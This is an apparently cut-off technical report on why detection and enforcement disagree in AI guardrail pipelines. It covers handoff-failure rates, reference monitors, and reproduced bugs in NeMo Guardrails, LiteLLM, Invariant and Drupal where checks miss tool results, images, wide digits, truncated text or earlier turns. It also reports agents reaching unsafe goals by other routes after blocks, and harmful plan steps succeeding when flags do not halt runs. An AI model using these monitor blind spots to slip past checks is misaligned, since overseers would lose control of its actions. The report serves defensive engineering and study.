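# Keeping detection and enforcement consistent inside AI safety pipelines

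## Detection, decision and enforcement, and the ways they can disagree

An AI safety pipeline is the software around a language model that checks what users send to the model, what it writes back and what it does with tools, and intervenes when something breaks a rule. A chatbot operator might use one to keep private phone numbers out of replies. A company that lets an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by calling other programs) work on its servers might use one to stop the agent from deleting files. In each case, one piece of software has to recognise the phone number or the deletion, and another has to act on it. The two can disagree, so a pipeline may correctly recognise a forbidden item but let it through, or block something that no check had flagged.

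A detector examines data and reports whether they match a safety rule. It may be a text pattern, a classifier (a model trained to sort inputs into categories), a probe (a classifier that reads another model's internal activity) or a full language model. The pipeline uses the detector's result to reach a verdict, such as allow, block, redact or escalate to a person. The enforcement point is the place in the system that carries out the verdict. A guardrail consists of a detector and an enforcement point around a model, which apply a policy to the model's inputs, outputs or actions. People mix up these steps in everyday speech. When they say that a filter "caught" a message, they may mean that the filter recognised it or that the message never arrived.

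### One reply and one tool call

Suppose a clinic runs a booking chatbot under the rule that no reply may contain a patient's phone number. Someone asks when the next free appointment is. The application sends the question and the conversation so far to the model, which drafts a reply that includes another patient's number. The detector checks the draft and returns a record: match found, rule "phone number", characters 112 to 123. The decision logic takes that record, looks up the policy for the rule and returns the verdict "redact". The enforcement point receives the verdict, the positions and the draft, and returns the text with the number replaced by a placeholder. The log receives the detector's record and, in a careful design, a separate entry for what the enforcement point did.

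An agent's tool call takes a similar route, except that the pipeline checks a structured request from the model. The request contains the name of a tool, such as a delete command, and an argument, such as the path of a folder. Without a check, the framework (the software library that runs the agent) would pass this request straight to the tool. A hook, which is code that the framework runs at a fixed point such as just before a tool call, pauses the request. The detector receives the tool's name and argument and returns a score, perhaps 0.93. The decision logic compares the score with a threshold of 0.8 and returns "block". The enforcement point then has to keep the framework from running the tool, and it gives the model an error message in place of a result. If the logging code runs when the verdict arrives, rather than when the tool would have run, the log can read "blocked" even if enforcement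 failed and the tool deleted the folder.

Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, reproduced a break of this kind in NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit for building guardrails. A pattern-matching detector correctly returned a positive result, but the framework let the output through. Nothing in that version translated the positive result into a decision to block, so a better pattern would not have helped. The repaired version added the missing translation and no longer let the same test text through. This is one of 18 cases that Liao confirmed across 11 groups of software projects. Liao chose the cases because they were feasible to reproduce, so they show that such breaks occur in real frameworks, but not how often.

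### Four outcomes and two rates

A guardrail's detector either flags an item or does not, and the system either acts on that item or does not, which gives four possible combinations.

| | The system acts | The system does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **The detector flags the item** | Agreement: flagged and handled | Handoff failure |
| **The detector does not flag it** | Unflagged action | Agreement: not flagged and let through |

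"Acts" here means that the system carries out the action the policy requires. If the policy requires only recording a certain kind of match, an item that goes through with a log entry is not a failure. If the policy requires redaction and the redactor (a component that removes part of a text and passes on the rest) removes the wrong ten digits, the system has not carried out the required action, and the case counts as a handoff failure.

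Two rates describe the disagreements:

- handoff failure rate = P(no action | flag), the share of flagged items on which the required action does not happen;
- unflagged action rate = P(action | no flag), the share of unflagged items that the system blocks or alters anyway.

The detector's own errors are measured separately, by its miss rate, P(no flag | harmful), and its false alarm rate, P(flag | harmless). Both depend on knowing which items really were harmful. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a study of runtime safety for agents, reports that the content-safety classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly flagged 9% of acceptable items. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads, it flagged 54% of the planted instructions, with 10% false alarms. Improving how the pipeline acts on flags would not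 recover the other 46%. The two disagreement rates can be calculated without judging harm, from a record of whether the detector flagged each item and what then happened to it, though a reliable estimate takes a large enough sample.

An invented example shows how the errors combine. Of 100 harmful items a detector flags 90, and the system acts on 81 of those 90 and on nothing else. The detector's recall, the share of harmful items that it flags, is 90%. End-to-end recall, the share on which the system acts, is 81%. Nineteen harmful items get through: ten that the detector missed and nine that it flagged and that the pipeline lost at the handoff, a handoff failure rate of 10%. A test of the detector alone would report 90% and show no sign of those nine. In general, if m is the miss rate, h the handoff failure rate and u the unflagged action rate, each measured on harmful items, then

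end-to-end recall = (1 − m)(1 − h) + m × u

which here comes to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81. A perfect detector with the same handoff would raise the figure to 90%, and so would a perfect handoff with the same detector. The second repair may well be the cheaper one.

The last term of the formula can hide disagreements between detection and enforcement. Suppose the enforcement point also contains a forgotten word list that happens to block nine of the ten harmful items the detector missed. The system now acts on 81 items that the detector flagged and nine that it missed, or 90 of the 100 harmful items. The detector's test and the end-to-end test both give 90%, yet the two components disagree about 18 items, which only an item-by-item comparison would reveal. The word list also blocks harmless items. Suppose the detector flags 20 of 1,000 harmless items, and the system acts on 18 of those and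 on 30 of the 980 that the detector passed. Users lose 48 harmless items, although the detector's own test predicts 20, and retraining the detector would not restore the 30 that the word list blocks.

Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, isolated the handoff from detection to enforcement by holding the detector fixed. The agents drafted a plan, reviewed it themselves and then executed it, and Wang inserted a harmful step into the plan. The harmful step succeeded in 48.3% of runs when the system only logged the review's flags and in 10.8% when any flag aborted the run. Wang attributes the remaining successes to runs on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in which flags still failed to trigger a halt. On harmless tasks, aborting on any flag wrongly stopped 1.6% of runs.

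Wang writes p_d for the chance that the review flags a harmful step and p_e for the chance that the controller then halts, so p_e is one minus the handoff failure rate. A system that detects 90% of harmful steps and halts on none of them looks the same from outside as a system that detects nothing. The gain from a better detector is also proportional to p_e, so when p_e is zero, better detection adds no safety. This arithmetic is sound, but Wang also gives 1 − p_d × p_e as a floor for the attack success rate, which does not fit the measurements. With p_e near zero, the floor is close to 100%, about twice the observed 48.3%. Many of the inserted steps evidently failed for reasons unrelated to the review. The formula describes how much gets past the check, not how much harm follows.

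The word "failure" is also open to dispute. Wang reports a p_e of roughly zero by default in all five agent frameworks examined, including AutoGen and LangChain, but adds that their designers introduced self-review to improve the quality of the work and never intended a flag to stop a run. The handoff failure rate is therefore near 100% for an operator who relies on the review as a safety check, but zero for a developer who uses it as proofreading, because no policy required a halt.

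### Reference monitors and complete mediation

Computer security researchers faced the problem of binding a check to an action half a century before language models. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but no commercial system could reliably isolate them from one another. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes an expert panel's solution, which the panel called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. The panel required any implementation to be tamper-proof, to be invoked on every attempt, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

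Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But a program had to call the operating system's supervisor to read or write files, and the hardware suspended the check while the supervisor worked on the program's behalf, which broke the second requirement. Counting the supervisor as part of the monitor would have broken the third, because the supervisor and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

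Anderson's monitor got an exact answer by looking it up in a list, whereas a guardrail around a language model relies on a detector that estimates. The three requirements therefore apply to the handoff from detection to enforcement, and a guardrail that meets all of them still lets through whatever its detector fails to flag. A detector that is itself a large language model cannot meet the third requirement, but the code that turns its flag into a block realistically can, because that code can be a few dozen lines long.

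Complete mediation, a principle from the mid-1970s, generalises the requirement that the system always invoke the monitor. The system must check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. If it stores an earlier approval to save time, it must update the stored answer when the permission changes. In an AI pipeline, every route from the model to a user or a tool must pass through the enforcement point, including retries and rarely used interfaces, and an edited tool call needs new approval even if an earlier version was approved.

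### Decision points and enforcement points

Large organisations later split the monitor in two. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), from the US standards institute NIST, calls the two parts the policy decision point, which works out whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point, which carries out the decision at the protected resource. They may run on different machines, so that one central service can decide for many resources. A third component, the policy information point, supplies the facts on which the decision rests. It is the closest match for a detector in an AI pipeline, which supplies facts such as "contains a phone number". A fourth, the context handler, translates the decision into a format the enforcement point accepts. The NeMo case lacked this kind of translation.

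With this split, the enforcement point needs a rule for answers that are neither yes nor no. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a widely known standard for such systems from the industry body OASIS, allows four decisions: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no policy covers the request) and Indeterminate (the decision point could not reach an answer, for example because of an error). It also describes three kinds of enforcement point. A deny-biased one allows a request only on a Permit, and a permit-biased one blocks a request only on a Deny. The standard does not define what the third kind, called basic, does with NotApplicable or Indeterminate. Two enforcement points can therefore receive the same Indeterminate, do opposite things and both conform to the standard. Engineers describe the same choice as failing closed (stopping material when a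 check crashes, times out or returns something unreadable) or failing open (letting it through).

Even a clear Deny may not lead to a refusal. In OASIS's standard, a decision may carry obligations, extra operations such as sending a notice, which the enforcement point has to perform along with it. When obligations accompany a Deny, the basic and permit-biased enforcement points must deny access only if they understand the obligations and can discharge them. Read literally, this rule does not require these enforcement points to refuse access if they cannot carry out an attached obligation.

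OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that develops the older standard, keeps the decision point, the enforcement point and the four decisions. It also explains the need for a common policy language: organisations usually configure each enforcement point separately, which makes policy changes expensive and unreliable and makes it nearly impossible to see what protection is in force overall. The forgotten word list in the example above is a small case of this problem.

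### Soundness and transparency

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies enforcers, programs that watch the sequence of actions another program attempts and can cut it short, suppress single actions or insert new ones. A correct enforcer must be sound, meaning that everything observable from outside obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any execution that already obeyed the policy. It needs both properties because an enforcer that always outputs nothing is useless but still sound for any policy that an empty output satisfies, while one that never intervenes is transparent even if it allows violations. *Edit Automata* also proves which policies each type of enforcer can guarantee, but these proofs assume that the enforcer can observe and change the relevant actions.

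Soundness and transparency correspond to the two rates when the policy refers to the detector's flags. Under the policy "no flagged item leaves unhandled", every handoff failure violates soundness, and every unflagged action that changes an item's meaning violates transparency. Under the policy people care about, "no harmful item leaves", the detector's misses and false alarms also count as violations. An enforcement point can therefore follow its detector exactly and still be neither sound nor transparent with respect to harm.

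The later *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) states transparency more strictly, as minimal necessary intervention, which means the enforcer must forward a new event unmodified if it keeps the output within the policy. Neither soundness nor transparency settles how much an enforcer may change once something does break the rules. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) credits this observation to Bielova and colleagues, who added a predictability requirement to rule out arbitrary changes. For the clinic's chatbot, deleting the phone number, deleting the sentence around it and withholding the whole reply are all sound, and all leave clean replies unchanged. The policy has to specify which one to use, or nobody can tell whether the enforcement point acted correctly.

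Ligatti and colleagues define both properties over whole sequences of actions, while many guardrails judge one action at a time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment with agents that handle transactions through tools. Even when 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. This finding comes from a single study, and the survey calls for independent replication.

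## When the detector and the rest of the system read different data

A detector can check only the data that the surrounding software passes to it, which may differ from what the model reads, what the user receives or what a tool executes. Suppose the clinic's chatbot starts sending appointment letters as attachments, but the phone-number detector still receives only the typed part of each reply. A letter goes out with another patient's number in it. The detector correctly found no number in the typed text, and it would have flagged the number if it had received the letter.

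The two disagreement rates do not register this loss. The detector did not flag the reply and the system did not act on it, which counts as agreement. To include such losses, the formula for end-to-end recall needs another factor, d, the share of harmful items whose evidence reaches the detector. Leaving out unflagged actions,

end-to-end recall = d × (1 − m) × (1 − h)

where m is now the miss rate on the items that do reach the detector. If a fifth of harmful items travel in a form that the detector never receives, a detector that flags 90% of the rest and a perfect handoff give 0.8 × 0.9 × 1, or 72%. A perfect detector would raise that only to 80%.

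### Liao's corpus of repairs

Liao looked for breaks of this kind, and for breaks between detection and action, in the repair histories of open-source AI frameworks. When developers fix a public project, its history keeps the version just before the fix and the version just after, so a researcher can run both and compare them. Liao gathered candidates from issue trackers, commit histories and pull requests (proposed code changes that a project's maintainers review before merging them). One search, which combined terms for monitors with terms for failures, contributed 195 references. Liao applied the same rule to every candidate and counted a case only if it met six conditions:

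1. The public history identifies both the version before the repair and the version after it.
2. Some evidence shows that the developers intended a safety check to cover the affected data, or data of an equivalent kind.
3. A canary (a harmless, known marker) sits only in the part of the data that the repair concerns, and behaves the same way on every run.
4. The monitor in the earlier version actually runs during the test.
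5. In the earlier version, the canary does not reach the monitor, or the decision that should follow does not happen.
6. The repaired version restores what was missing, whether that was the monitor's view of the canary or the decision.

The second condition separates a broken safeguard from a missing feature. The main evidence of intent was an existing test in eight cases, a discussion among developers in five, the documentation or the meaning of a setting in four, and the behaviour of an equivalent part of the system in one. Liao excluded loud crashes, ordinary new features, unmerged fixes, and earlier versions that failed closed.

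Eighteen cases from 11 project groups met all six conditions. Twelve are in Python and the other six in TypeScript, Java or C#. LiteLLM, a gateway that lets an application reach many model providers through one interface, accounts for four. Promptfoo, a tool for testing language model applications, accounts for three, NeMo Guardrails and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel for two each, and seven other projects for one each. Liao sorted the cases into four families by the first link that broke between evidence and decision.

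| Family | What went wrong | Cases | Project groups | Cases in which the developers already meant the check to cover the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The evidence sat on a part of the data that the monitor did not use | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Adapter | A positive result did not lead to the required action | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Authority | Several fields described one event and the monitor used the wrong one | 4 | 4 | 3 |
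| Surface | A newly supported kind of data went around the check | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The NeMo case belongs to the adapter family. The last column adds up to nine. In eight of the remaining cases, the framework had begun to support a new form of data but an existing policy did not cover it. Liao classes one case separately. A developer might call some of those eight unfinished features, but for an operator who has switched the guardrail on, the effect is much the same either way, because the application keeps running and reports no error.

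Fourteen of the 18 cases reached an enforcement decision. In five, the earlier version let through content that the repaired version blocks, filters or rewrites. In three, a tool ran or a request continued past a point where the framework should have stopped it, for example to ask a person. In six, a hook, a limit or a rule update that the operator had configured did not take effect. The strength of the evidence varies across these 14 cases. Seven tests observed the framework's own action, six reached an enforcement boundary that depends on configuration, and one showed the consequence only in an artificial downstream component. The other four cases did not reach an enforcement decision. In three of them, evidence was lost on its way to a verifier or a safety prompt, and in one, it was hidden from a channel that people use to observe the system.

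### Why the counts give no failure rate

Liao picked cases that were feasible to reproduce, so the apparently equal split between families may reflect which failures are easy to reproduce as much as which failures occur.

Two further searches came closer to sampling. Liao reviewed a random batch of 55 merged pull requests and confirmed no cases. Later, Liao fixed the rule in advance and went through 300 recently closed pull requests, 186 of them merged. Search terms matched 27 of the 300. Liao excluded 23 of those, confirmed one as a new case outside the 18, and was still trying to reproduce the other three.

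These results suggest that such repairs make up a small share of all code changes, but they don't establish the exact share. If one merged change in 50 repaired a failure of this kind, a random batch of 55 would still contain none about a third of the time. The pass over 300 depended on search terms, so it would miss a repair described in other words. More importantly, counting repairs in pull requests cannot show what share of running guardrails receive incomplete data. A failure that nobody has noticed leaves no repair to find, and a single repair may concern a setting that thousands of operators use or one that nobody uses.

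The corpus also doesn't show how often an update breaks a working guardrail. To measure that, Liao would need an older version in which the check worked, and none of the 18 cases includes one.

### Evidence in a field that the check does not use

Liao's main example of a carrier failure comes from Invariant, an open-source analyser that checks an agent's record of messages and tool calls against rules such as "send no email to anyone but Peter after reading the inbox". In Invariant Labs' *Agents and Traces*, an assistant message in this record is an object containing a role, some text and a list of tool calls, each with its own identifier, name and arguments. A tool's output is a separate top-level entry in the record.

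In the agent loop that Invariant gives as an example, the monitor goes through the whole record before each round of tool calls, and can do so again afterwards. Old actions therefore come up for inspection repeatedly. The software marks new entries as pending, presumably so that the monitor stops the agent for what it is about to do and not for what it did ten steps ago. In Liao's reconstruction, the failure then unfolds as follows:

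1. The model produces an assistant message with a forbidden tool call inside it.
2. The software marks the message as pending, but puts no mark on the tool call within it.
3. The rule engine, which does look inside messages, finds the tool call and reports a violation.
4. A filter keeps only violations that concern pending objects. The tool call has no mark, so the filter discards the violation.

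In this report's terms, the result is a handoff failure because the detector flagged the call. But improving the code that stops tool calls would not have helped, because the data lacked a label. A test with a forbidden phrase in the message's own text would probably have passed too, since the outer object did have the label.

More often the text never reaches the detector. LiteLLM's developer guide *Adding Guardrail Support* describes how the gateway prepares a request for checking. The code copies each piece of text into a flat list and records its location, the guardrail checks the list, and the code writes the returned texts back to those locations. Copying and writing back both depend on knowing where each provider's format keeps its text. In the guide's sample code, a request without the expected field goes through unchecked.

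Anthropic's format stores ordinary text in a field named "text" and tool output in one named "content". Anai-Guo (2026), in *fix(guardrails): scan Anthropic tool_result content blocks*, reported that LiteLLM's code read only "text". Every guardrail that relied on this code therefore missed file contents, database rows and replies from other services, and a secret key in a file could pass unexamined. Anai-Guo's first correction read the right field but still wrote the checked text back to "text". An automated reviewer pointed out that a redacting guardrail would then appear to succeed while the original tool output stayed in the request. Anai-Guo then changed the code to record the exact position of each piece of text.

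Another automated review found the opposite mismatch, in which the corrected code would check text that an operator had chosen to leave out. LiteLLM's setting for excluding tool messages from checking identifies them by the role "tool", but Anthropic's format places tool results inside messages with the role "user".

Comparing counts can catch some of these errors. According to LiteLLM's *Generic Guardrail API*, the gateway rejects a request in the newer Responses format if the guardrail returns one text per message and the number of texts differs from the number of pieces the gateway extracted. This check cannot detect a piece that the gateway never extracted.

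### Two fields that describe one event

When a model asks for a tool, its response usually has a text field, meant for a reader, and a structured field with the tool's name and arguments. In the authority family, the monitor uses one description of an event while something else determines what happens. Liao gives the example of a harmless text accompanied by a tool call in the structured field. Suppose the text is "I'll look up your appointment" and the structured field contains a request to delete a folder. The monitor reads the text and finds nothing wrong, and the framework then executes the structured request. Unlike an empty field, the text looks like a complete and valid message, so neither the monitor nor a person reading its log has any reason to suspect that something is missing.

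A monitor that reads only the structured field has the reverse problem. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Tool Calls*, a guide to its Dynamo software for running models, describes responses in which the structured field is empty and the raw markers of a tool call appear in the message text. From the response alone, a developer cannot tell whether the error came from the model or from the parser, the code that turns the model's output into structured fields. The monitor would find nothing to check in such a response. This does no harm if the text only goes to the user, but if a later component recovers the call from the text and runs it, the call runs unchecked.

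Model providers also fill the two fields differently. In *Agent returning tool call and response together*, a thread on the Agno agent framework's forum, one participant traced a fault to xAI's Grok, which returned tool markup and reasoning in the text field along with the structured calls. OpenAI's models left the text field empty in the same situation. The participant could reproduce the fault only with an older Grok model, and the thread is about untidy replies, not a failed guardrail. Still, a developer who has tested a monitor on one provider's responses cannot assume that another provider will put the same information in the same fields.

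Fields can conflict about who acts as well as about what happens. In Liao's other example, a framework replaces the agent its users know with an internal copy when it runs. A rule tied to the public agent may not match the copy.

These repairs make the monitor read the field that controls the outcome. That is straightforward when only one field can cause an action. If either of two fields can, the monitor has to read both. It would be reasonable to stop whenever they disagree, although some harmless requests would then fail because of a provider's careless formatting.

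### Kinds of data added after the check

In a surface failure, the check still works for the kinds of data its developers had in mind, but the framework now handles another kind that the check doesn't cover. Liao lists image parts, requests in a newer format and pieces of a live stream. One of the two NeMo Guardrails cases concerns prompts that combine text and images. The framework passes the text of a message to the monitor, which finds nothing. It then assembles the full prompt, including the image that the monitor never received, and sends it to the model.

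Newer request formats cause the same problem even without images. OpenAI's older chat interface carries the conversation in a field named "messages", while its newer Responses interface uses "input" and divides the content into different item types. The release notes for LiteLLM's *v1.91.3* describe a fix to shared code that had been passing text guardrails an empty payload on the newer interface. The notes for *v1.90.4*, which includes the same fix, list eight affected guardrails, including Azure Content Safety, products from Lakera and IBM, and the gateway's own detector for secret keys. An operator who ran two of these as a precaution could therefore lose both at once. The notes describe the fix as restoring coverage, which implies that the checks had worked on this interface before they failed and were repaired, a full sequence that Liao's cases lack.

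Text can also get garbled when it shares a message with images. OpenAI's chat format allows a message's content to be either plain text or a list of text and image parts. nac7 (2026), in *fix(llmrails): normalize OpenAI multi-part content to string before rail evaluation*, reported that NeMo Guardrails gave its checks a printout of the whole list, including brackets and field names, instead of plain text, and that the checks let harmful messages through. The printout would still contain the user's words, so a simple pattern might match them even where a language model used as a judge gets the message wrong. nac7's tests confirm that the text now arrives in the right form, but they do not measure how often the garbled form caused a check to fail.

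nac7's proposed repair joins the text parts and drops the images. For a message that consists only of an image, the text check receives an empty string. The operator needs a separate check for the image, such as the one in NVIDIA's *Add Multimodal Content Safety Using a Vision Model*, which asks a model that can read images to judge them.

Some products leave such gaps on purpose and document them. Fiddler's *LiteLLM Guardrails* describes a commercial guardrail that checks message text and the arguments of tool calls. To keep requests working, the guardrail also accepts images, tool definitions and metadata, but it never scans them. AWS tells users who test images with its Bedrock guardrail service to check that they have enabled the image content filters. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes a stricter default for the LiteLLM gateway when it uses that service. The gateway scans small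 PNG and JPEG images, and refuses any request that contains a PDF, a video, an audio file or an image given only as a web address, because the service cannot scan them. An operator can switch this refusal off. Fiddler's product therefore fails open on images it does not scan, while LiteLLM's default fails closed, so a "guardrail passed" log entry means something different in each.

Tool calls are also a gap in the Bedrock setup. The service has no content type for them, so by default LiteLLM sends it only message text and tool results. Two newer settings convert tool calls and tool descriptions into ordinary text for scanning. The gateway will not load a configuration that combines either setting with a mode that would skip the scan. This is useful because an operator could otherwise turn on a check that never runs.

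The AI module for Drupal, an open-source system for managing websites, let users assign a pattern-matching guardrail to a model's output, but the guardrail's output function never checked the output. It always returned a pass, with a note that output processing did not apply. The user ajv009 reported this in March 2026, in *RegexpGuardrail::processOutput() unconditionally returns a PassResult without ever running the configured regex pattern*. A ready-made configuration assigned four such guardrails, for email addresses, phone numbers, credit cards and bank account numbers, to both input and output. It was described as protecting both directions, but only the input checks worked. OASIS's access-control standard has separate answers, Permit and NotApplicable, for a check that passes and one that does not apply. Drupal's function used one answer for both, so the rest of the system could not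 distinguish an output without an email address from an output that had not been checked.

### Different readings of the same text

Even if the detector receives the right field, it may read the characters differently from the model or the user. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, often allows several spellings of what people regard as the same text. For example, é can be one character or an e followed by a separate accent, and digits have both an ordinary form and a wide form common in Japanese typing. Unicode defines four normalisation forms, which convert such variants to a uniform spelling. NFC and NFD unify only spellings that the standard treats as fully equivalent, such as the two versions of é. NFKC and NFKD also convert wide digits to ordinary ones.

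Suppose the clinic's detector looks for the digits 0 to 9, and the chatbot writes a phone number in wide digits because the patient did. The pattern misses the number if the text is not normalised or is normalised with NFC, but matches it after NFKC. Even a shared pattern can behave differently in two components, because the usual symbol for "any digit" matches wide digits by default in Python but not in JavaScript. A Python detector could therefore flag the number while a JavaScript redactor using the same pattern misses it.

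The obvious remedy is to normalise the text once, before the detector, and pass the result to everything that follows. This is usually safe with NFC. NFKC can change the meaning, since it turns 10² into 102, so an enforcement point that forwards the converted text would damage harmless messages and violate transparency. The alternative is to check the NFKC version and forward the original. The two may differ in length, so the software has to map the detector's positions back to the original before it can redact anything. Normalisation is also a limited defence, because none of the four forms merges lookalike letters from different alphabets.

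Data formats add their own encodings. JSON, the text format in which most models supply the arguments of a tool call, lets software write any character as a numeric code. The tool decodes the argument before using it, so a detector that searches the undecoded version may search a different string. LiteLLM decodes the arguments before it sends them to Bedrock, and blocks those nested too deeply to scan. With any encoding, the detector should read the text after the same decoding steps as the component that will use it. Too few steps hide text from the detector, and too many can make it flag something that the tool will never receive.

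### Text longer than the check can read

Detectors are often smaller than the models they guard and accept less text at a time. Many small text classifiers read at most 512 tokens, the word fragments into which language models divide text. If software silently cuts a 4,000-token document to fit, the classifier checks only the first 13% of it. The main model accepts far more text and reads the whole document, but the system treats a clean result from the classifier as if it covered all of it.

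Some checkers return an error when a text is too long, which is safer than silently cutting it, provided the calling software blocks the text when it gets an error. In a proposed code change, giulio-leone describes such a checker, Amazon's Bedrock guardrail service, which has a limit of 25,000 characters per call. The proposed change splits long texts into pieces within the limit, checks each one, and applies the strictest result to the whole text. Once the service blocks a piece, the software skips checking the rest.

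Splitting covers every character, but a phone number that falls across a cut appears whole in neither piece. Overlapping the pieces solves this for short items. If a 512-token classifier moves forward 448 tokens at a time, neighbouring pieces share 64 tokens, and any item of up to 64 tokens appears whole in at least one piece. The 4,000-token document then needs nine pieces, each of which can raise a false alarm. If the false alarm rate is 1% per piece and errors are independent, the strictest-result rule would wrongly stop about 8.6% of harmless documents of this length. An operator who raises the threshold to compensate will miss more short items.

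Overlap between windows does not help when the harm comes from combining distant passages, such as a code word defined on page one and used on page ten. Only a detector whose window fits the whole document can judge that. Images also take up space in the window. NVIDIA advises users of its image check to keep image size and prompt length within the judging model's context length, which leaves the operator to enforce a limit that the check depends on.

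### Checks that read one message of a conversation

A chat application typically sends the model the entire conversation with every new message. A guardrail may receive the same history but examine only the last message. *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, by abhisekmazumdar, describes this problem in two guardrails in Drupal's AI module, one that matches patterns and one that keeps the conversation to permitted topics. In the report's example, a user asks something the guardrail would normally catch, then sends a harmless follow-up. The guardrail examines the follow-up and passes it, even though the conversation as a whole may break the rule.

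Whether this is a fault depends on what happened to the first message. The guardrail examined it when it arrived, because it was the newest message then. If the application removed everything the guardrail blocked, every message left in the history has passed, and checking only the newest message is enough to enforce a rule about single messages. OpenAI therefore advises developers to add a message to the history only after it passes its check. An application that records a message before checking it leaves blocked text in the history, where the model will read it on the next turn.

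The reasoning also assumes that the operator's own software keeps the history, but many interfaces accept the whole conversation from the caller, who can include earlier turns that no guardrail has examined. The reasoning does not apply to rules about a conversation as a whole, such as a ban on assembling dangerous instructions through a series of individually harmless questions.

Operators have understandable reasons to check less text, such as reducing cost and delay and avoiding blocks caused by older system messages. LiteLLM offers an experimental setting that sends Bedrock only the latest user message and limits attachment checks in the same way. The gateway also has a more careful option that stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of each text that has passed, separately for each conversation. On later turns it scans only new or edited text, or everything if it has no record of the conversation.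 If a caller inserts an invented earlier turn, the gateway still sends it for scanning because the text has no matching fingerprint. LiteLLM recommends a full scan for policies that need to consider new text together with old.

The stored fingerprints can keep an approval in force after the permission behind it has ended, which is the problem that complete mediation addresses. LiteLLM stores them by guardrail name and conversation, for 24 hours by default. If an operator tightens a guardrail's rules but keeps its name, text that passed under the old rules would apparently remain approved until its fingerprint expires.

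A guardrail can also check the wrong message. WSO2, which makes software for managing web interfaces, gives an example configuration in *AWS Bedrock Guardrail* that checks the content of the first message in the request. The example request has only one message, so the test works. In an application that starts every request with its own instructions to the model, the same configuration would check those instructions and never the user's words. The configuration also checks only the text field of the response, so it misses any tool calls in the structured field.

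Checks that read the conversation history can still read only a limited amount of it. The language model judge in OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* looks for attempts to persuade a model to break its rules, including attempts that build up over several turns. By default it reads up to ten turns, and an operator can reduce this to one. OpenAI tested the judge on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks, but did not publish a comparison with the same judge limited to one turn, so the results do not show how much the shorter setting reduces detection.

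## When a correct detection produces the wrong response or none

Even when a detector receives the right text and recognises the problem, other code has to interpret its result. That code has to treat "true" as either "safe" or "dangerous", compare a score with a threshold, and handle detector crashes. If the developers of this code and the detector made different assumptions, a correct detection can lead to the wrong response even though each component passes its own tests.

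### The NeMo Guardrails regex case

The failure that Liao reproduced in NeMo Guardrails came from such a mismatch. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the toolkit list a new guardrail based on regular expressions, or regexes, which are text patterns such as "three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen, four digits" for a US Social Security number. It apparently arrived with version 0.21.0, which GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* (2026), a copy of the project's changelog, dates to 12 March 2026. An operator can set separate patterns for user messages, for the model's replies and for documents that the application retrieves as background. NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration* describes what should happen when a reply matches:

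1. The detector returns a record with three fields: "is_match", which is true if any pattern matched, the text it checked, and a list of the patterns that matched.
2. The bot answers with a standard refusal.
3. The flow, a scripted sequence of steps, aborts.

Before the repair, the detector returned a correct record with "is_match" set to true, but the reply went out anyway. The cause was the toolkit's output mapping, a function that converted a detector's result into a decision to block or allow. A detector's author could attach a mapping written for it. Otherwise, the toolkit used a fallback, whose rules appear in NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping*.

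| What the detector returns | Fallback decision | Effect if the detector reports danger |
|---|---|---|
| True | Allow | A dangerous reply passes |
| False | Block | A harmless reply is lost |
| A number of 0.5 or more | Allow | A high-risk reply passes |
| A number below 0.5 | Block | A low-risk reply is lost |
| Anything else | Allow | Every reply passes |

The regex detector's record is neither a boolean (a true-or-false value) nor a number, so it fell into the last row, the fallback, which allowed the reply without reading the "is_match" field. The repair added a mapping, apparently the function listed in NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.regex.actions*. That function takes the detector's record and returns "blocked" when a pattern matched.

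The fallback in the last row of the table would have applied to other mistakes too. The toolkit is written in Python, where a function that ends without returning a result gives the special value None. A detector with a missing return line would therefore have approved every reply under the fallback.

The separate mapping mattered even though the toolkit's flows already contained instructions to refuse and abort. NVIDIA later explained that it replaced the mechanism because an explicit decision is visible to every runtime, meaning every component that executes guardrails (NeMo has two, LLMRails and IORails). This suggests that some code ran a detector without following its flow and had only the mapping to determine the response. If so, a developer who tested the guardrail through its flow could have seen a refusal, even though the same match had no effect when other code ran the detector.

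This kind of failure is hard to notice in ordinary use because clean replies pass correctly and the detector's records are accurate. The current detector logs the patterns that matched, so a detection can appear in the log even when the system blocked nothing. Liao compared full and partial tests on five of the reproduced cases and found that checking only whether the detector had matched would not have exposed the NeMo fault.

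This failure is easy to find, however, once someone tests the handoff. Every handoff on the affected path failed because the fallback made the same decision about every record. One canary is enough to reveal that, whereas estimating a classifier's miss rate may take hundreds of examples.

Other guardrails do not necessarily make up for such a fault. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* introduces customers to the toolkit with a setup that uses only built-in detectors, including the regex detector, and makes no calls to a language model. In such a setup, no LLM judge would check the text if a regex match were lost.

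### Opposite meanings of true and false

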